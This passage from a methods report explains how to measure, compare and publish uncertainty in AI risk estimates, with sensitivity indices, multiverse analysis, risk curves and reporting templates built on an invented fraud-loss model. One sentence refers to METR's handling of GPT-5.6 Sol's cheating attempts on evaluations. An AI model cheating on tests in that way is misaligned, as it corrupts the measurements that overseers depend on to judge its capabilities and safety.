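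The OECD analysts found a similar pattern in the technology index. The separate effects of their five choices added up to 50% of the variance in how far the countries' ranks shifted, while the total indices, which count each interaction once for every choice involved, added up to 160%. The weighting method explained only 4% of the variance alone but 33% with interactions, so an analyst who varied only the weights might have concluded that they hardly mattered.

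Estimating both indices for k inputs takes about n × (k + 2) runs of the model, where n is typically in the hundreds or thousands. With n at 1,000, the loss model would need 5,000 runs, which take little time for a formula but a long time for a slow simulation. If analysts have only existing data, they can fit a simpler model to the data and calculate the indices from its predictions, as *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) proposes. Errors in the simpler model then also affect the indices.

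Variance can be the wrong measure, particularly if the main worry is an extreme loss. Kucherenko and Song therefore measure how far fixing an input moves a chosen percentile of the result. For the 95th percentile of the log loss, damage's share rises to 81% under one of their measures, with 13% for success and 6% for attacks.

### When inputs are related

The neat division into 9%, 18% and 73% requires independent inputs. But an analyst may not know, for example, whether criminals will mainly attack large firms, which lose more money but are harder to break into. High damage would then go with a low chance of success. On the other hand, if the doubt is about how skilled the criminals are, both inputs may be high together. A correlation between the logarithms of success and damage changes the first-order indices as follows:

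| Correlation | Attacks | Success | Damage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 15% | 0% | 64% | 79% |
| 0 | 9% | 18% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 53% | 83% | 143% |

With a correlation of −0.5, lower damage exactly offsets a higher chance of success on average, so the index for success is zero even though success is one of the model's three factors. With a correlation of 0.5, learning the chance of success also provides information about damage. Both indices count that shared information, so they no longer divide the variance into separate parts.

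The first-order index is still useful for deciding which input to investigate first. The OECD handbook recommends starting with the input that has the highest index, whether or not the inputs are independent, because learning its true value reduces the variance most on average. But the analyst needs to know how the inputs are correlated to calculate the index.

### Borgonovo's delta

Sobol indices assume that variance adequately describes the uncertainty, as *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) points out. Emanuele Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions instead:

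δ = ½ × E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | X)| dy]

Here f(y) is the distribution of the result, and f(y | X) is its distribution once the input X is known. Half the area between the two curves is the amount of probability that moves when the analyst learns X. Delta is the average of this amount over all values of X. Delta is 0 if the input has no effect, and it can't exceed 1.

In the loss model, delta is about 0.10 for attacks, 0.15 for success and 0.44 for damage. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) notes that delta doesn't change when a transformation keeps results in the same order, so these values are the same for the loss and its logarithm. This is an advantage over Sobol indices, which gave damage either 44% or 73% depending on which of the two was used.

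The same review lists independent inputs as an assumption of delta, while the paper on laser cavities allows dependent inputs. The formula supports the second view, since it requires only the distribution of the result before and after learning X. With dependent inputs, however, delta also reflects what X reveals about the other inputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of X.

Murray and colleagues calculated delta for the four main factors in SaferAI's nine models of cyberattack risk, both without AI and at two levels of AI ability. No single factor could explain the distribution of the total loss, and they concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. This result doesn't show how much each factor contributes to the increase in losses.

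Their conclusion is stronger than that finding alone supports. In the three-input model, damage clearly dominates, yet learning its value moves only 44% of the probability on average. Delta also makes inputs look more equal than variance shares do. Damage's variance share is about eight times that of attacks, but its delta is only about four times as large. Sobol indices for SaferAI's models would help show whether the four factors are similarly important, particularly since experts disagreed much more about quantities such as damage than about probabilities.

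Delta also weights a shift in the middle of the distribution the same as one in its tail. An input that matters only in rare disasters can therefore have a low delta and still account for much of the expected loss.

### Running every reasonable analysis

The methods described so far mostly vary numbers. A multiverse analysis also varies decisions about the data, the statistical model and the summary. The analyst lists the defensible options for each decision, runs every compatible combination and reports all the results. A specification curve sorts those results from lowest to highest and shows the choices that produced each one, so readers can see which choices go with high or low figures.

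Suppose the loss model requires three decisions: whether to report the median or the mean, whether to set the standard deviation for damage at 1.4 or 0.7, and whether to treat success and damage as independent or give them a correlation of 0.5. The four specifications that report the median all give $10 million, while the four that report the mean give $18 million, $24 million, $39 million and $63 million.

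Every specification in a multiverse should estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, the most common result may just reflect how many irrelevant options the analyst included. Here, the decision to invest in the safeguard depends on the expected loss, so the four medians should be excluded. Including them puts five of the eight results below $20 million, which would make the safeguard look like a bad investment. Only one of the remaining four results is below $20 million.

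Even specifications that answer the same question are not equally plausible. If an analyst splits one option into three minor variants, its results appear three times as often, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. The share of specifications that support a conclusion is therefore not the probability that the conclusion is true.

Analysts can weight specifications by how well they predict data not used to fit them, the kind of test METR used to compare its alternative curves. Suppose one specification's average logarithmic score is 0.02 better than another's. Over 100 independent held-out results, the total difference is 2, which gives a likelihood ratio of e², or about 7 to 1, in favour of the better one. Over ten results, the ratio is only about 1.2 to 1. Held-out results from similar tasks aren't independent, so the evidence would be weaker than these ratios imply.

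Weighting models by how well they predict held-out data works only for choices that affect those predictions. Two growth curves can fit past time horizons equally well and still give very different forecasts. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no outcomes to hold out, so the weights have to come from judgement. Analysts can state those weights and test how much the result changes with different ones.

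### Who chooses the alternatives?

A more basic objection is that a sweep covers only the alternatives someone thought of. The economist who merged some of Carlsmith's six steps, for example, kept the assumption that the failure of any one step would prevent the catastrophe. Running thousands more combinations wouldn't have tested that assumption.

Adversarial choice reduces this problem. People who doubt the conclusion propose the alternatives, and a search within agreed limits finds the combination that weakens the conclusion most. In the safeguard example, a critic allowed to lower every median by up to 20% would find the combination that reverses the conclusion, while a defender changing one median at a time would miss it. The outcome still depends on the limits, because a critic can overturn almost any conclusion if they are wide enough. Critics can also share a blind spot with the analyst,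 so it helps to recruit some from other fields.

Another weakness is that the analyst chooses the input ranges. Saltelli and colleagues describe how an honest analysis can produce an inconveniently wide result, which tempts modellers to "massage" the uncertainty in the inputs. In the loss model, lowering the standard deviation for damage from 1.4 to 0.7 cuts the top of the 90% range from $149 million to $62 million. It also lowers damage's share of the variance in log loss from 73% to 40%, so the change hides both the uncertainty and its main source. Someone who wants the evidence to look inconclusive can widen the ranges instead.

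Analysts can guard against this by fixing the ranges, and the reasons for them, before they see any results. For damage per attack, they might commit to the lowest and highest figures in a named set of insurance records. For politically important models, Saltelli and colleagues also recommend sensitivity auditing, in which a reviewer checks whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input ranges. Fixing a range in advance prevents analysts from adjusting it to suit the result, but the range can still be wrong. If the insurance records contain no extreme attacks, for example, the range will leave them out too.

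## What should be published alongside the figure?

Sensitivity checks help readers only if analysts publish the results. In the previous section's invented model of cyberattack losses, the expected loss was $39 million a year. A reader who sees only that number can't know that the median was $10 million, or that a narrower range for the damage per attack would have cut the expected loss to $18 million. Researchers have proposed several additions to a headline figure that would show this, and most take only a few lines.

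### What reports leave out now

AI safety benchmarks usually lack uncertainty intervals, and they often omit other information too. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 34% state which risks they don't test. Just 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the counts as rough trends.

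In an initial review of 22 studies on hiring software, Wilson and colleagues found none that formally described the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.

Official guidance leaves many details unspecified. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to estimate and model the systemic risks of their most advanced AI models with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define these methods. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who also noted the lack of standard templates for reporting benchmark results. NIST's advice on stating assumptions is more specific, but it concerns benchmarks, not estimates of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers every stage from planning to mitigation but leaves out recording and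 reporting to keep the project manageable.

### From a worst case to a family of curves

Risk analysts in other fields have a scale for how fully an estimate describes uncertainty. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, set out six levels, which Touzet and colleagues consider highly relevant to AI. The examples in this table are invented:

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example: invoice fraud with AI |
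|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard exists | Criminals could use AI to forge invoices |
| 1 | The worst case | Thieves empty every firm's bank account |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | $2 billion a year |
| 3 | A best estimate | $40 million a year |
| 4 | A risk curve, which gives the chance of exceeding each amount of damage | A 3.7% chance of more than $500 million in a year, and so on for other amounts |
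| 5 | A family of risk curves | Three experts' curves, which put that chance at 0.1%, 1% and 10% |

The level 4 curve averages the three experts' curves. At $500 million, it would look the same if all three experts had answered 3.7% instead of giving answers that differ a hundredfold. A single curve mixes variation from year to year with lack of knowledge. At level 5, the distance between the curves shows how much the experts disagree, and so how far better evidence might move the estimate.

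Most public AI risk estimates measure only what AI systems can do, according to Touzet and colleagues. They don't estimate damage, so they are at level 0. The forecasting tournament's median of 3% for human extinction by 2100 is a best estimate, which is level 3. SaferAI's models of cyberattack risk come close to level 4, but their distributions describe the average yearly loss and leave out variation between years. Plotting each expert's distribution separately would show the disagreement between experts without new data.

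Not every decision needs a level 5 analysis. A worst-case estimate is enough if guarding against the worst case is cheap. In *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Abrahamsson (2002) suggests that each industry set its own guidelines and consider requiring a fuller analysis for more complex problems.

### Intervals, distributions and alternatives

An interval is more useful when it comes with a sentence listing the errors it covers. If METR noted that its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out errors in the human completion times, a reader who doubts those times would know that the true uncertainty is wider.

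The mean and median together show roughly how lopsided a distribution is, and the full distribution lets readers calculate whichever summary they need. In one example, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations by an AI model might cost a medium-sized platform each year. They multiply five factors:

- a failure rate of 0.6%
- a 1% share of relevant requests
- a 0.2% chance of legal action
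- 3.6 million requests a year
- damages of about $31,600 per case

Yu and colleagues present the product, about $14,000, as an order of magnitude. But the $31,600 is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging on a logarithmic scale, and an expected cost requires the ordinary mean. They also give the damages two standard deviations higher, $2.9 million. If damages follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, their ordinary mean is about 13 times the geometric mean, and the expected cost is about $175,000 a year. Readers can calculate this only because the paper includes the spread.

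Results under alternative assumptions are most useful when each assumption has a clear name, as with METR's three ways of treating GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts. Readers can then choose the assumption that suits their question.

Jackson and colleagues extend this idea to whole models, recommending that the field maintain several models of the same risk and compare the results. Differences between the results show which assumptions matter most. Agreement should raise confidence, but only to the extent that the models don't share the same weak assumption. Models that disagree about the size of a loss may still rank the possible defences in the same order, which is sometimes all a decision requires. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the models, as weather forecasters do. The separate results should then appear next to the average, because the average alone would hide the disagreement.

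### Answers, data and versions

Publishing each expert's answers, as MIT did, lets readers pool them differently. For estimates with several steps, the data should keep each person's answers together, under a pseudonym if necessary. In the survey based on Carlsmith's six steps, mixing different people's answers nearly halved the mean risk.

Experts' reasons can reveal misunderstandings that their estimates don't show, such as the misread question about ransoms in Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) requires assessors to log their reasoning, known uncertainties and potential biases, so that others can trace how uncertainty at one stage affects later stages.

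Publishing data and code allows others to find mistakes. Yu and colleagues estimate how often users receive harmful replies by multiplying the share of test requests that an AI model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19.4% of test requests about violence and extremism, and such requests made up 0.79% of real ones. The product is 0.15%, but the paper gives 1.15%, which can't be right because harmful replies to these requests can't outnumber the requests. For sexual content, the paper gives 0.12%, but its inputs give 0.90%. The two results may have been swapped, although they still wouldn't match the products exactly. Readers can check these results only because the paper reports its inputs.

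Some evidence, such as a detailed attack plan, must stay confidential. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. An independent reviewer with full access could at least state whether the confidential evidence would raise or lower the published figure.

A version number shows whether two figures are comparable. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact AI model, the date of access, the settings, the prompts and the version of any AI judge. A log of corrections should also record what changed and by how much the figures moved. Without METR's note about correcting its regularisation mistake in March 2026, someone comparing time horizons from February and April might have thought that recent systems had become less capable.

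### Likelihood and strength of evidence

An estimate of 5% doesn't by itself show how much trust it deserves. One such estimate might come from thousands of observations and another from a short discussion among people who had never considered the question. The second is much more likely to change when new evidence arrives.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, rates likelihood and confidence separately. It uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Its confidence ratings run from very low to very high and depend on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Wilson and colleagues similarly recommend stating whether the knowledge behind a probability is strong, moderate or weak. Even a careful study produces weak knowledge when there is little data on its subject, so this rating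 doesn't grade the analysts.

Another option is an interval probability, a range such as "between 20% and 57%" in place of a single probability. It differs from a credible interval because the assessor doesn't say which values inside the range are more plausible. Wilson and colleagues show how such a range can arise. They analysed how an AI model ranked equally qualified job applicants whose names suggested that they were white or Black men, and counted how often the outcome was discriminatory:

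| Definition of discrimination | Share of cases | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One group's selection rate is below 80% of the other's | 55.4% | 54.1–56.7% |
| One group's selection rate is below two thirds of the other's | 20.7% | 19.7–21.8% |

Each confidence interval is narrow because the study had plenty of data, but switching definitions changes the result by 35 percentage points. Wilson and colleagues combine the two intervals into an interval probability of 19.7% to 56.7%. This shows more of the uncertainty than either confidence interval alone, but it still covers only two definitions and one measure of fairness. It also gives only upper and lower limits on the expected harm, which may not be enough to settle a decision.

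*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* instead uses fixed bands of odds, so that assessors don't have to claim more precision than they have. According to Touzet and colleagues, its method multiplies three probabilities: that an AI system has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses it, and that harm results. The uncertainty compounds, so if each probability's band spans a factor of ten, the range for the product spans a factor of a thousand.

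### Comparing a figure with a threshold

Uncertainty matters even more when a figure determines whether a company may release an AI system. Abrahamsson warns that comparing a risk estimate with a fixed target is "a fairly arbitrary exercise" unless the analysis describes its uncertainties. The invented loss model shows why. These four specifications all have a median of $10 million:

| Range for damage per attack | Success and damage | Expected loss | Chance that the loss is above $100 million |
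|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Independent | $18 million | 2% |
| Narrow | Correlated | $24 million | 4% |
| Wide | Independent | $39 million | 8% |
| Wide | Correlated | $63 million | 12% |

If a regulator limits the expected loss to $20 million, only one specification passes. If the rule instead allows at most a 5% chance of a loss above $100 million, two pass. A report should therefore give both the expected loss and the chance of exceeding the threshold under each specification, and the regulator should state which of these two measures the limit applies to.

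More uncertainty can raise or lower the chance that a loss exceeds a threshold. For a threshold of $5 million, which is below the median, the chance falls from 73% in the first specification to 64% in the last, because a wider distribution also puts more probability on very small losses.

Some thresholds specify the size of the harm but not its probability. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, California's law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies might disagree about whether a 0.1% chance is plausible, so publishing the probability would let outsiders see how likely a harm must be for each company to count it.

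Jackson and colleagues add that the right kind of estimate depends on its use. A rough or low estimate may be good enough for deciding which defence to improve first, but checking a safety limit may require an upper bound. Many current models cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so their estimates are effectively lower bounds. If such a model's estimate of the expected loss is $25 million, the true figure is above the $20 million limit, provided the model is right about the cases it covers. If the estimate is $15 million, the true figure could be above or below the limit.

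Engineers often deal with this problem by adding a safety margin, and Yu and colleagues suggest doing the same for benchmark results. A margin of 1.5 would raise the lowest expected loss in the table from $18 million to $27 million, above the limit. Analysts should also publish the figure without the margin, because margins multiply. If three teams each add a factor of 1.5 to their part of an estimate, the combined estimate becomes about 3.4 times as high, which may be more cautious than anyone intended.

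### One number or many?

There are good reasons to publish a single number. A regulator eventually has to allow or block a release, and many readers will skip a long table. Touzet and colleagues point out that numbers make it easier to rank risks and weigh them against benefits. A report with twenty specifications and no main result also leaves readers free to pick the one they like.

On the other hand, Touzet and colleagues warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Rounding helps a little. "About 12 hours" describes Opus 4.6's time horizon better than "11 hours 59 minutes" when the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.

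A single number is also easy to quote out of context. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from inadequate chatbot replies to US teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts. Their total for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times the total for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, because they assumed that Sol had about 20 times as many of these conversations. Both models' replies fell short of the standard 12.5% of the time, and Sol's potential harm per conversation was lower, at 0.34 compared with 0.52 on the paper's scale. The total is useful for deciding where improvements would help the most teenagers, but not for choosing the safer chatbot.

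Short summaries are meant to meet both needs. Wilson and colleagues propose an AI Risk Report Card with six parts: the activity, its possible consequence, severity, chance variation, lack of knowledge and an overall rating. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether it helps readers. A summary can also leave out important results. Their example card for the hiring study includes the 54–57% result and the experts' disagreement about what counts as harm, but omits the 21% result under the other definition.

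A short statement should therefore include the alternatives that would change a decision. It can also supply a sentence for quotation that contains both the main number and a range, so that a journalist with little space doesn't have to choose between them. Here is an invented statement based on the loss model:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Sentence for quotation | Small firms' expected losses are about $39 million a year, but other reasonable assumptions give $18 million to $63 million. |
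| What the figure measures | Average yearly losses of small firms in one country from AI-assisted invoice fraud |
| Distribution | Mean $39 million, median $10 million, 90% credible interval $0.7 million to $149 million |
| Errors the interval covers | Doubt about the number of attacks, their chance of success and the average damage |
| Errors it leaves out | Variation between years, new kinds of fraud, better defences |
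| Comparison with the limit | The limit on expected losses is $20 million. The main estimate is above it, as are two of the three alternatives ($24 million and $63 million). The third, with a narrower range for damage, is below it ($18 million). |
| Largest source of uncertainty | Damage per attack |
| Strength of evidence | Weak: 30 insurance claims, five experts and no records of failed attacks |
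| Published material | Claims data without names, code, and each expert's answers and reasons under a pseudonym |
| Version and corrections | Version 1.2. Version 1.1 counted some claims twice. Removing the duplicates lowered the expected loss from $43 million to $39 million. |
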